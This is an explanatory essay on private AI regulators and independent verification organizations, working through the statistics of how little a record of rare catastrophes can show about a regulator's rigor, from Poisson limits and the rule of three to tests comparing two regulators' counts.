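# Judging private AI regulators by rare catastrophes: what incident counts can and cannot show

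## Private AI regulators and the record they would be judged on

In a regulatory market, a government sets the outcomes an industry must achieve and licenses private regulators to see that the industry achieves them. Every company in the industry must hire one of these regulators and submit to its oversight. The regulators write the technical rules, while the government checks their results and can withdraw the licence of a regulator whose results are poor.

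Clark and Hadfield proposed such a scheme for artificial intelligence in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), which first circulated in December 2019. The current and much fuller version is Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2026), published in the law journal *Jurimetrics*. Gillian Hadfield is at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark is at Anthropic, one of the companies that such a regulator would oversee. Both had posts at OpenAI when the first version came out.

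Lawmakers in the United States have also written bills and laws that use similar bodies, called independent verification organizations (IVOs). All of these schemes are hard to apply in practice because a regulator's licence can depend on outcomes only if there are enough outcomes to judge. Car accidents are common enough, but an event that kills dozens of people may not occur for decades, whether the regulator is good or bad.

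### Who licenses whom

Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, private regulators would sell regulatory services to the companies that build or deploy AI. The regulators could be for-profit firms or non-profit organisations. The government would require the companies to buy these services, and would license and audit the regulators. A private regulator's power over its clients would come from its contracts with them and from a government authorisation to collect fines or impose requirements.

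The private regulator chooses its own methods. It can write rules and inspect for compliance, as regulators traditionally do, but the authors hope it will do more. They want a market mainly because competition should draw money and engineers into new tools for supervising AI, which they doubt the public sector would ever build. A regulator of self-driving cars, for instance, might demand access to the data the cars produce and use machine learning to spot behaviour that raises the risk of accidents. It could then ask the company for a risk assessment, or develop the means to change the cars' algorithms itself.

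A company that must hire a regulator would often prefer a lenient one. Hadfield and Clark reply that private regulators would compete only on cost and efficiency, because the government sets the quality by refusing or revoking the licence of any regulator that cannot show the mandated outcomes. But if the government cannot tell which regulators achieve those outcomes, companies will drift towards the cheapest and least troublesome ones, and nothing else in the design will stop them.

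For self-driving cars, the government could set thresholds for accident rates or traffic congestion, alongside looser principles such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. It would track accidents and work out how much each private regulator had contributed to any excess. A regulator whose clients had too many accidents would risk suspension, new conditions on its licence, or revocation. Under the proposal, this threat has to be realistic, which requires enough business in each field to support several regulators, clients who can switch between them easily, and perhaps a cap on each regulator's market share.

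Accident rates work well for judging regulators of cars because cars crash often. A large fleet has enough accidents in a year to give a meaningful rate, and if a regulator let that rate double, the increase would soon show in the data.

### The frontier-model example

The article's other worked example does not include an accident rate. It concerns the risk that someone uses a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, to make a biological weapon. The regulatory service is red-teaming, in which testers try to get past a model's safeguards. The government would announce a date by which every developer of a frontier model must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. It would then appoint experts to decide which companies deserve a licence.

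The experts would start from a general principle, roughly that a company's testing must justify "high confidence" that a model will not give non-state actors extra help in producing listed toxins, even under the best known attacks. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and which attacks are the best known. They would advise likely applicants, rule on the first batch of submissions, and then keep re-examining the licensees' systems and performance, fairly often at first. Hadfield and Clark expect the principle to gain more detailed requirements or specific metrics over time.

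They call this oversight of outcomes too, and in one sense it is, since the experts care whether the model would help a terrorist and don't prescribe how to test it. But the experts judge the methods and test results before any harm has occurred, rather than counting attacks. This is closer to how an engineer approves a bridge than to how a transport ministry uses crash statistics.

The promise to base licences on results is most convincing for common harms, and the proposal relies on expert judgement for the harm that worries people most about frontier models. That seems the right choice, but the record will still matter. Once a private regulator has been at work for a few years, somebody (the regulator, a client, or a minister who wants to renew the licence) will point out that no catastrophe has happened under its oversight, and the licensing agency will need to know how much weight to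 give that.

### What the current texts provide

Connecticut law requires a pilot programme for IVOs. The Connecticut General Assembly first enacted it as section 33 of SB 5, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), then repealed that section and replaced it with section 47 of HB 5222, *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (2026). Sources that place the pilot in SB 5 are therefore out of date. UConn's *2026 Legislative Session Summary* (2026) correctly names HB 5222 as the act that requires it.

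In a bill analysis, the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes the replacement as "substantially similar" to the original, with the same limit of five approved bodies. The terms and dates below come from section 33 as enacted in SB 5, and readers who rely on them should check them against section 47.

The state's Department of Consumer Protection runs the pilot from 1 July 2027 to 30 June 2030 and may approve at most five IVOs. The IVOs assess whether AI models meet standards that reflect best practices for preventing personal injury, property damage, data privacy harms and other harms. The department, with a policy institute at the University of Connecticut, must evaluate the pilot and recommend legislation by 31 December 2028, eighteen months after the pilot starts. The institute reports to the legislature a month later.

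Connecticut's scheme differs considerably from a regulatory market. Developers do not have to take part, and the evaluators may consider how far the industry chose to participate. An IVO's clients will therefore be developers that wanted verification. These may well be the careful ones, so a good record could owe as much to them as to the IVO. The state also sets fewer of the goals than Hadfield and Clark propose. Each applicant names the risks it means to cover and proposes its own definition of an acceptable level of risk, with metrics, target levels and a method of measurement. The department then fixes the scope in a memorandum of understanding with each body. Two IVOs might end up covering different harms and using different measures, in which case their records would not be directly comparable.

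Verification gives a developer a modest legal benefit. If a private party sues over an injury or property damage that an AI model caused, the developer may offer its verification as evidence, provided the harm falls within the IVO's approved scope. It cannot do so against the attorney general or a state agency, and the evidence creates no presumption in its favour. A developer that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored its corrective demands cannot use its verification as evidence at all.

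Each IVO must share data with the department and report to it every year, so the department will hold the record. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026), written in April, lists the attorney general as the recipient of the reports, but the enacted section 33 requires them to go to the department. The commissioner may suspend or revoke an approval on several grounds, including when a verified model causes harm that exposes a material deficiency in the IVO's methods.

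The harms in the pilot range from privacy breaches upwards, and many will be common enough to count. Connecticut's SB 5 defines catastrophic risk separately, in a section that protects whistleblowers at frontier developers. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must either give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The definition excludes information that anyone could have found in similar form elsewhere.

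These conditions make events harder to count. Even when an event kills more than fifty people, someone has to decide what the model contributed and whether a human was meaningfully in charge before the event goes on a regulator's record. A few doubtful cases hardly affect the rate of common accidents, but when the record contains one event or none, a single decision can determine whether it shows a catastrophe at all.

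The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, sets the same threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It provides for licensing IVOs and would apply only to developers above certain revenue and spending thresholds, which few companies meet. California took a lighter approach with SB 813 and AB 1405, which keep audits voluntary. Both were signed on 9 September 2026, after reports in August that SB 813 had failed.

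When a law covers few developers, each private regulator has few clients. Hadfield and Clark want several regulators competing in every field. Suppose the law covered ten developers and five regulators shared them equally. Each regulator would have two clients, and its record would reflect those two companies nearly as much as its own work.

### Rate, regulator-year and the Poisson formula

A regulator's catastrophe rate, r, is the expected number of catastrophes per year among its clients. Catastrophes are rare, so r is a small fraction. A rate of 0.1 means one catastrophe every ten years on average, though two could happen in the same year and then none for thirty.

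The unit of observation is the regulator-year, or one regulator observed for one year. Connecticut's whole pilot could yield 15 regulator-years if the department approved five IVOs on the first day and kept them all for the full three years. The evaluators who report at the end of 2028 would have at most 7.5.

Nobody can observe a rate directly. What an agency sees is a count, and the same rate can produce different counts by luck. The Poisson formula gives the probability of each possible count k over T years:

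P(k) = (rT)^k e^(−rT) / k!

The product rT is the expected number of catastrophes in the period. The number e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1.

The formula comes from dividing the period into a large number n of short slices, each with probability rT/n of containing a catastrophe. The chance that no slice contains one is (1 − rT/n)^n, which approaches e^(−rT) as n grows. There are about n^k / k! ways to choose the slices in which k catastrophes fall, and each choice has probability (rT/n)^k. The product of these two terms is (rT)^k / k!, the formula's other factor.

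As a small calculation, take one regulator with a rate of 0.1 and watch it for three years, the length of the Connecticut pilot. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Then:

- P(0) = e^(−0.3) = 0.741
- P(1) = 0.3 × 0.741 = 0.222
- P(2) = (0.3² / 2) × 0.741 = 0.033

In roughly three cases out of four, this regulator would finish the period with no catastrophes on its record, even though its clients cause one every ten years on average. The probability of three or more catastrophes is about 0.004.

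Incident counts are more informative for self-driving cars than for catastrophes because the standard deviation of a Poisson count, its typical distance from the expected value, is the square root of that expected value. If a regulator's self-driving clients have 400 expected accidents a year, the actual number will usually be within about 20 of 400, an error of 5%, so one year's count is enough to distinguish it from a rival with 500. With 0.3 expected catastrophes, the standard deviation is 0.55, nearly twice the expected number.

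The Poisson model assumes that r is constant over the period and that one catastrophe makes the next neither more nor less likely. Both assumptions fit AI poorly. AI systems change from one year to the next, and after a catastrophe every developer and regulator would presumably change its behaviour within weeks. A single flaw might also affect several developers at once. Clustered events provide less information than the same number of independent events, so the Poisson figures, if anything, overstate what a record can show.

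Counting in regulator-years treats all regulators as equally exposed, even though one may oversee the largest developer in the country and another only two small ones. Developers can also switch regulators, so a model that one regulator approved may cause damage after its developer has moved to another. The agency would need a rule for deciding which regulator's record should include the event.

### Five regulators

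Suppose a government has licensed five private regulators, the most that Connecticut allows. Some are rigorous, and the clients of each cause a catastrophe once every 100 years on average, a rate of 0.01 a year. Others are lax, and the clients of each cause one every 10 years on average, a rate of 0.1 a year. The licensing agency knows that both kinds exist but not which regulator is which, and for now it can judge them only by their records.

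| | Rigorous regulator | Lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Rate (catastrophes per regulator-year) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Average interval between catastrophes | 100 years | 10 years |
| Probability of at least one in a given year | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Expected number in 3 years | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| Expected number in 15 regulator-years | 0.15 | 1.5 |

Both rates are hypothetical, because no AI regulator yet has a record from which anyone could estimate a real one. The tenfold gap between them is deliberately wide. Governments would care about much smaller differences, such as one regulator allowing twice as much risk as its rivals, and a record that cannot distinguish 0.01 from 0.1 cannot detect those.

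Catastrophe rates add up across regulators. If all five are rigorous, their clients together cause 0.05 catastrophes a year, or one every 20 years. If all five are lax, the figure is 0.5, or one every two years. With four rigorous regulators and one lax one, the total is 4 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.14 a year, or about one every seven years. The lax regulator's clients account for 0.1 of that 0.14, so a catastrophe in this mixed group has a five in seven chance of falling on the lax regulator's record and a two in seven chance of falling on a rigorous regulator's.

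## What a record without catastrophes shows

Suppose the five regulators, four rigorous and one lax, have been working for five years. Their clients together cause an expected 0.14 catastrophes a year, or 0.7 over the period, so the chance that none has happened is e^(−0.7), about 50%. In that case, the licensing agency has only five identical records to judge by.

From a record with no catastrophes, the agency can calculate an upper limit on the regulator's catastrophe rate and how strongly the record favours a rigorous regulator over a lax one. Both calculations start from the Poisson probability of no catastrophes, P(0) = e^(−rT).

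### The rule of three

The higher a regulator's rate, the less likely it is to have a clean record. A regulator whose clients cause a catastrophe every few months would almost certainly have had one by now, so even a short clean record excludes rates that high. By convention, statisticians exclude every rate at which a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The upper limit is then the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

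e^(−rT) = 0.05

rT = ln 20 = 2.996

r ≈ 3/T

This is the rule of three: after n patients without a complication, the maximum risk of that complication is 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in the 1983 *JAMA* article *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues at the University of Cologne urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can rule out only a risk of death above 3%.

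Eypasch and colleagues restrict the formula to more than 30 patients. With fewer, 3/n is too high. For ten patients it gives 30%, while the exact limit is 26%. Regulator-years don't have this problem, because a catastrophe can happen at any moment and the Poisson formula treats time as continuous. The rule therefore works from the first day, but its early limits are too high to be useful. After one clean year, the agency can exclude only rates above three catastrophes a year.

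In the running example, the agency needs 30 clean regulator-years to exclude the lax rate of 0.1, since 3/30 = 0.1. It needs 300 to show that a regulator's rate is no higher than the rigorous 0.01. After five clean years, the upper limit on the rate is 0.6, six times the lax rate.

A regulator with a rate of exactly 0.01 catastrophes a year has only a 5% chance of going 300 years without one, because that is how the limit is defined. If a government renewed licences only for regulators with 300 clean years, it would turn away about 19 out of 20 rigorous regulators with that rate.

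A regulator with a true rate above 3/T would have had a clean record less than one time in twenty. This doesn't imply that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below 3/T, though people often read the limit that way.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using the upper limit as a cautious estimate of the rate can backfire when the estimate is used in a further prediction or decision. They prefer to use all the available information and carry the full uncertainty through the calculation.

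The cautious limit could mislead a licensing agency that treated it as an estimate. A regulator with five years free of catastrophes has a limit of 0.6 catastrophes a year, and a newcomer with one such year has a limit of 3. The agency would treat the newcomer as five times as dangerous when the only difference is that it opened later. It would also expect five established regulators to have a total of three catastrophes a year, even though they had none in the previous five years.

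### The likelihood ratio of a clean record

The rule of three deals with every possible rate at once. If the agency believes that a regulator is one of two known kinds, it can compare just those two. It divides the probability of a clean record under a rigorous regulator by the probability of the same record under a lax one:

e^(−0.01T) / e^(−0.1T) = e^(0.09T)

This is the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1 means the record is equally probable either way, so it doesn't support the agency's case. Each year without a catastrophe multiplies the ratio by e^0.09, or about 1.09.

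| Clean regulator-years | Chance if rigorous | Chance if lax | Likelihood ratio | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 98.5% | 86% | 1.14 | 2 |
| 5 | 95% | 61% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 90% | 37% | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 74% | 5% | 15 | 0.1 |

A lax regulator has a 61% chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, so the agency should expect a clean five-year record from most lax regulators as well as nearly all rigorous ones. A clean 30-year record is substantial evidence of rigor, because a rigorous regulator is 15 times as likely to have one as a lax regulator. But by then, a quarter of rigorous regulators would have had at least one catastrophe.

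A single catastrophe changes the likelihood ratio far more than a clean year does. The Poisson formula for one event has an extra factor of rT, which is ten times larger for the lax regulator, so one catastrophe divides the ratio by ten. It takes about 26 clean years to offset that. One catastrophe in five years gives a ratio of 0.16, which means the record is about six times as probable if the regulator is lax.

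These figures depend on the tenfold gap between the two rates. If the lax regulator's rate were 0.02, only twice the rigorous one's, the ratio after T clean years would be e^(0.01T), which is 1.05 after five years and 1.35 after 30.

The ratio is also not the probability that a regulator is rigorous, since that depends on how common lax regulators were to begin with.

After the Gulf of Mexico oil spill in 2010, the columnist Robert Samuelson blamed complacency caused by success. The industry had been producing close to 1.6 million barrels a day and spilling only a few hundred a year. The Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington (CEPR, 2010) replied that such disasters are almost by definition rare, and that a competent regulator would not let a long absence of them affect its judgement.

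CEPR's claim is close to right over the few years before a licence comes up for renewal. Taken literally, though, it goes too far, because 30 years without a catastrophe should make an agency doubt that a regulator's catastrophe rate is 0.1 a year.

### Connecticut's evaluation

Connecticut's IVO pilot has a fixed evaluation date, so anyone can calculate in advance how much evidence the evaluators will have. The Connecticut General Assembly changed the other dates when it replaced section 33 of SB 5 with section 47 of *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), the enacted form of HB 5222. The new section takes effect on 1 October 2027, three months later than the original, and ends the pilot on 31 March 2031 instead of 30 June 2030. It also drops the memorandum of understanding that the department would have signed with each IVO.

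The evaluation is still due by 31 December 2028, so IVOs can operate for at most fifteen months before then. Five IVOs approved on the first day would accumulate 6.25 regulator-years. If all five were lax, the chance of no catastrophe would be e^(−0.625), or 54%. If all five were rigorous, it would be 94%. Under the repealed dates, they would have accumulated 7.5 regulator-years, and the chances would have been 47% if lax and 93% if rigorous.

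So a pilot in which every IVO was lax would more likely than not reach its evaluation without a catastrophe. A record without catastrophes is only 1.8 times as likely if every IVO is rigorous as if every IVO is lax. With four rigorous IVOs and one lax one, the chance of such a record is 84%, and it would not show which IVO was lax.

Even 6.25 regulator-years is optimistic, because the department has to develop the programme and review applications before it can approve anyone. If that took six months, the evaluators would have 3.75 regulator-years, and an all-lax pilot would have no catastrophes 69% of the time. Waiting until the pilot ends in 2031 would give up to 17.5 regulator-years. An all-lax pilot would then have no catastrophes only 17% of the time, compared with 84% for an all-rigorous one, but the legislature would have received its recommendations more than two years earlier.

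The law lets the evaluators use measures other than catastrophes. The policy institute at the University of Connecticut will set the criteria, which may include whether the pilot met its targets for reducing harm and whether the verification standards were effective. The commissioner can also revoke an IVO's approval for having an ineffective or misleading verification process, even if no verified model has harmed anyone. The commissioner would have good reason to give the IVO's clean record little weight in that decision.

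### When catastrophes cluster

All these probabilities depend on the Poisson assumptions, which fit AI poorly. If catastrophes come in clusters, long quiet periods are more common than the formula implies.

If a lax regulator can expect three catastrophes over 30 years, and they arrive one at a time, the chance of a clean record is 5%. But the regulator's clients may share a component, so that one flaw always causes catastrophes at three of them at once. The expected total is still three, but it now comes from an average of one triple catastrophe every 30 years, and the chance of a clean record rises to e^(−1), or 37%.

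A more general calculation lets the expected number itself vary. An agency rarely knows the conditions that will apply over the next few years, such as how capable the models become or whether attackers find a weakness common to all of them. Call the expected number of catastrophes in the period x, and suppose that x varies around an average of m according to a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for quantities that cannot be negative. A parameter k, the shape, controls how widely x varies. Its standard deviation is m/√k, so a small k means wide variation. (This k has nothing to do with the count k in the Poisson formula.)

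For any particular x, the chance of a clean record is e^(−x). The overall chance is the average of e^(−x) across the distribution. The gamma density is proportional to x^(k−1) e^(−xk/m), so multiplying it by e^(−x) only changes the k/m in the exponent to k/m + 1. The integral is then the ratio of these two numbers raised to the power k:

P(0) = [(k/m) / (k/m + 1)]^k = (1 + m/k)^(−k)

As k becomes large, x hardly varies and the formula approaches the Poisson value e^(−m). Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving for m gives a replacement for the rule of three.

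| Shape k | Chance of a clean record when m = 3 | 95% upper limit on the average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (Poisson) | 5% | 3/T |
| 5 | 10% | 4.1/T |
| 1 | 25% | 19/T |
| 0.5 | 38% | 200/T |

With k = 0.5, the upper limit after 30 clean years is nearly seven catastrophes a year, so the record does not rule out any rate that people were worried about. In the Connecticut evaluation, the same k raises an all-lax pilot's chance of a clean record from 54% to 67% but leaves an all-rigorous pilot's chance at 94%, so the likelihood ratio drops from 1.8 to 1.4.

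The size of the effect depends on how long conditions last. The formula draws x once for the whole period, which would suit a decade in which no capable attacker was interested in AI. If conditions changed at random every year, good and bad years would largely average out. With k = 0.5 and x redrawn annually, a lax regulator would have a 6.5% chance of 30 clean years, only slightly above the 5% the Poisson model gives.

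Nobody can estimate k from a record of zeros, because a low steady rate and a high erratic one can fit that record equally well. An agency has to take k from another source, perhaps industries with longer histories, or report its results for several values of k. I would distrust any analysis that quoted 3/T for an AI regulator without mentioning that its clients might fail together.

### The same limit in software

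Engineers ran into this problem decades ago with the software that helps fly aircraft. Some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure to show this, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on ten thousand machines.

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reviews the other kinds of evidence that engineers might use. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the failures that engineers find and fix during testing. Structural models give credit for backup components, and some arguments rely on the developers having followed good practice. Each kind of evidence supports only a modest claim. Combining them supports a stronger claim, but one that often still falls short of the required reliability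 by several orders of magnitude.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that society can use such a system with limited confidence in it, decline to use it, or set a less demanding requirement, at least at first. The last option is openly a political decision about acceptable risk.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA's Langley Research Center. They found that the standard statistical methods require impractically large amounts of testing and that reliability growth models do not remove the need for it. They also questioned the reliability figures for fault-tolerant software, in which separate teams program the same function so that one version can cover for another's mistakes. Those figures assume that the versions fail independently, which Butler and Finelli found problematic.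 Adding up five regulators' years without a catastrophe similarly assumes that the regulators' clients fail independently.

Nearly twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message still held. Some requirements had become even harder to demonstrate. The protection system of a nuclear reactor proposed for Britain could fail no more than once in a billion demands, a limit a hundred times stricter than the one for Sizewell B, an earlier British reactor.

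Much faster computers let engineers run far more simulated tests than before. Doubt then shifted to the test set-up, including whether the program that judged each result as right or wrong could be trusted. AI regulators will probably face the same problem. An agency can run a million simulated attacks on a model's safeguards, giving it far more cases to count than real catastrophes ever will. Its confidence would then depend on how closely the simulated attackers resemble real ones and whether the grader correctly identifies dangerous answers.

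Littlewood and Strigini also objected to two uses of their work. Some readers wrongly said they had proposed a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can demonstrate, when the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it. Others argued that since nobody could prove the one-in-a-billion figure, the aviation industry was right to certify software without proof.

They had paraphrased that industry's standard, DO-178B, as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody could prove that a system achieved it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". A regulatory market could have the same problem if the government set a maximum catastrophe rate and then accepted three years without a catastrophe as proof that a regulator had met it.

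Some later work gets further by changing the design of the system. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby studied safety systems with two channels. Either channel can prevent an accident, and the second is simple enough that it might contain no faults. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how an assessor can use simple arithmetic to turn evidence about such a system into a probability.

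If the complex channel fails once in 1,000 demands and engineers are 99% sure that the simple one is perfect, the chance that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 100,000. Engineers can show this without running 300,000 failure-free tests, but the result depends on the 99% figure, which comes from checking the simple channel thoroughly. A frontier model is far too complex to check that way, but some safeguards outside it, such as a physical barrier between the model and laboratory equipment, might be simple enough.

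### Catastrophes that leave no one to record them

Some catastrophes would kill everyone who might have counted them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the past look safer in the historical record than it was.

If 100 planets each have a 50% chance of a disaster that kills everyone nine times out of ten, then on average 50 will have no disaster, 45 will lose all their inhabitants, and five will have the disaster and survive. Of the 55 planets that still have inhabitants, five, or 9%, have the disaster in their past. Inhabitants who estimated the risk from the histories of surviving planets would therefore get 9% instead of 50%.

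The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that survivors' estimates are biased in this way. Roughly, he argues that survivors also have the evidence that they are alive, which is more probable if disasters are rare. If a disaster always kills everyone, the chance of surviving T years is e^(−rT), the same as the chance of a clean record for any other kind of event, so survival counts as evidence in the ordinary way. The disagreement is over whether people may count their own existence as evidence or must take it as given.

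A licensing agency cannot count a catastrophe that destroys it, but this has little effect on licensing decisions because almost every event above the FRONTIER Act's threshold would leave the agency intact. If one catastrophe in 100 killed everyone, the agency's record would omit about 1% of the expected events.

A more ordinary selection effect could distort the record far more. If the agency revokes a regulator's licence after its first catastrophe and later reviews only the regulators that still hold licences, every record it sees will be clean. Suppose a government licensed ten lax regulators and removed each one at its first catastrophe. After ten years about four would remain, each with a clean ten-year record. To avoid this bias, the agency has to count the removed regulators' years of oversight and their catastrophes too.

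## Comparing regulators by their counts

After a few catastrophes, the regulators' records will differ and people will want to rank them. Suppose one regulator's clients have caused three catastrophes and another's have caused none over the same period. The licensing agency needs to know how often two equally good regulators would end up that far apart by luck.

Statisticians usually compare two such counts with the conditional test. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, trace it to a 1940 paper by Przyborowski and Wilenski. In that paper's example, a buyer of clover seed found three seeds of a weed called dodder in a sample from the delivered sack, while an equal sample taken before shipping had none. If the sack had not changed in between, all three seeds would still fall in the same sample one time in four. The same probability applies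 when one regulator has had three catastrophes and another none.

### How the test works

Let regulator A have a catastrophe rate of a and regulator B a rate of b, and observe each for T years. The probability that A's clients cause k catastrophes and B's cause n − k is the product of two Poisson terms:

[(aT)^k e^(−aT) / k!] × [(bT)^(n−k) e^(−bT) / (n−k)!]

The total for both regulators also follows a Poisson distribution, with expected number (a + b)T. The probability of n catastrophes in all is therefore ((a + b)T)^n e^(−(a+b)T) / n!. Dividing the first expression by the second gives the probability of each split once the total is known. The exponentials and the T's cancel:

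P(k out of n) = [n! / (k!(n−k)!)] × [a/(a+b)]^k × [b/(a+b)]^(n−k)

Given the total number of catastrophes, the number that occur under regulator A follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. Each catastrophe occurs under A with probability a/(a + b), where a and b are the catastrophe rates under A and B. If R is the ratio a/b, that probability equals R/(1 + R). It is 1/2 if the rates are equal, 2/3 if A's rate is twice B's, and 10/11 if A's is ten times B's.

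Since T has dropped out, the agency doesn't need to know how common catastrophes are in general. *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates* (2020) makes the same point about machines, for which the test works the same way whatever the base failure rate. The drawback is that when two regulators have equal exposure, the agency learns about their relative merits only from catastrophes, not from quiet years.

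To get a p-value, the agency assumes the regulators are equal, finds the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one in the same direction, and doubles it because either regulator could have been the worse one. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is statistically significant. *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates* (Fay, 2022) explains the case for conditioning on the total. The one-sided version of the test is the most powerful of all unbiased tests, meaning tests that are at least as likely to detect a real difference as to raise a false alarm.

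### Six catastrophes at the least

The most uneven split possible puts every catastrophe on one regulator. With equal regulators, the two-sided p-value for that split is 2 × (1/2)^n:

- 3 catastrophes: 0.25
- 4 catastrophes: 0.125
- 5 catastrophes: 0.0625
- 6 catastrophes: 0.031

If two regulators have five or fewer catastrophes between them, the difference in their counts cannot be significant at the 5% level, however lax one of them is. Six can be enough, but only if all six happen under the same regulator. If one regulator's catastrophe rate is ten times the other's, the chance that all six happen under the laxer one is (10/11)^6, or 56%, so the test would miss the difference nearly half the time.

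Seven or eight catastrophes are worse than six. A split of 7–1 has a p-value of 0.07, so the test still requires a clean sweep, which becomes less likely with every extra event. The power drops to 51% with seven and 47% with eight. With nine, a split of 8–1 is enough, because its p-value is 2 × (1 + 9)/512 = 0.039. The power is then

(10/11)^9 + 9 × (1/11) × (10/11)^8 = 0.424 + 0.382 = 0.81

Nine is therefore the smallest total that gives 80% power, the usual target in study design. Power falls back below 80% at totals of ten and eleven, then stays above it from twelve onwards.

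A twofold difference takes far more events. A standard approximation divides the combined margin for error by the distance between the two shares, 2/3 and 1/2, and squares the result:

n ≈ [(1.96 × √(1/2 × 1/2) + 0.84 × √(2/3 × 1/3)) / (2/3 − 1/2)]² = (1.376 / 0.1667)² ≈ 68

The 1.96 sets the 5% significance level and the 0.84 sets the 80% power. The exact binomial calculation gives 72.

| Catastrophes in total | Least uneven split that reaches 5% significance | Power if the rates differ tenfold | Power if the rates differ twofold |
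|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | None | 0% | 0% |
| 6 | 6–0 | 56% | 9% |
| 9 | 8–1 | 81% | 14% |
| 12 | 10–2 | 91% | 18% |
| 20 | 15–5 | 99% | 30% |
| 72 | 45–27 | Nearly 100% | 81% |

These figures assume that the catastrophes have already happened. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson find the power of a comparison over a planned period by adding up the Poisson probabilities of every pair of counts that would be significant. For one lax and one rigorous regulator watched for three years, the expected total is 0.33 and the chance of six or more catastrophes is about one in 700,000, so the comparison has almost no power.

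Fay gives an example in which one group had nine events and another had two, with similar time at risk. The rates differed nearly fivefold, but the p-value was 0.0501, and the 95% confidence interval ran from no difference to a 46-fold difference. Even after eleven catastrophes, an agency might be unable to tell whether one regulator was worse than another.

### When exposure differs

The minimum of six assumes equal exposure. If one regulator has t times as many years of oversight as the other, each catastrophe occurs under it with probability tR/(1 + tR), so even equally good regulators have different expected counts. If a newcomer with one year of oversight and an established regulator with five are equally good, each catastrophe has a one in six chance of occurring under the newcomer. Three catastrophes under the newcomer and none under the established regulator would then give a p-value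 of 2 × (1/6)^3 = 0.009, which is significant.

A regulator with most of the market can look worse than its competitors because of its size. If it has 80% of the exposure and is no worse than they are, all six catastrophes would still fall on it 26% of the time. If the agency measured exposure by number of clients, or by how much people use the clients' models, instead of by years of oversight, a different regulator might look worse.

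When exposure is unequal, the result can depend on how a two-sided p-value is defined. In Fay's example, doubling the smaller tail gives 0.050, while the definition used by another standard software routine gives 0.033. An agency that chose between these definitions after seeing the records could pick the verdict it preferred, so it should specify the method in its rules beforehand.

### Tests that need fewer events

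The conditional test is strict because counts come in whole numbers, which keeps its real false-alarm rate below 5%. Statisticians have proposed alternatives with rates closer to 5%. In *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, Gu, Ng and colleagues compared several of them by simulation, including the mid-p test, which gives the observed split only half its usual weight, and the likelihood ratio test, which compares how well the data fit equal rates with how well they fit the best pair of unequal rates. They favoured the likelihood ratio test, along with certain others.

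Krishnamoorthy and Thomson's E-test estimates a common rate from the total, then adds up the probabilities of all pairs of counts, whatever their total, that would look at least as uneven as the observed pair. For the clover seed, it gives a p-value of 0.088, compared with 0.25 from the conditional test. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson found that the E-test's false-alarm rate seldom went above 5%, and then only slightly, and they expected most practitioners to prefer the test.

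With equal exposure, these methods reach two-sided 5% significance after the following numbers of catastrophes, if all of them fall on one regulator.

| Test | Fewest catastrophes needed | How often equal regulators would split that many so unevenly |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 6 | 3% |
| Mid-p | 5 | 6% |
| E-test | 4 | 13% |
| Likelihood ratio (approximate) | 3 | 25% |

The tests in the lower rows can keep their false-alarm rate near 5% overall because that rate includes all the occasions when too few events happen for any verdict, which are nearly all occasions if catastrophes are rare. But an agency about to act on a 3–0 split already knows that three catastrophes have happened. When three happen, two equally good regulators would produce a 3–0 split one time in four, and the accused regulator's lawyers would cite that figure. The conditional test is therefore the better choice for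 a licensing decision, even though it needs more events.

A one-sided test also needs only five catastrophes, since it does not double the p-value. The test would be legitimate if the agency had named the suspect before any of the catastrophes happened. If the agency picked the suspect because of the record, it would be using the same events both to choose the suspect and to test the suspicion.

### Ten comparisons among five regulators

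Five regulators make ten pairs (5 × 4 / 2). If the agency tested each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 50%. The Bonferroni correction limits this risk by dividing the 5% among the ten tests, so each pair is tested at the 0.5% level.

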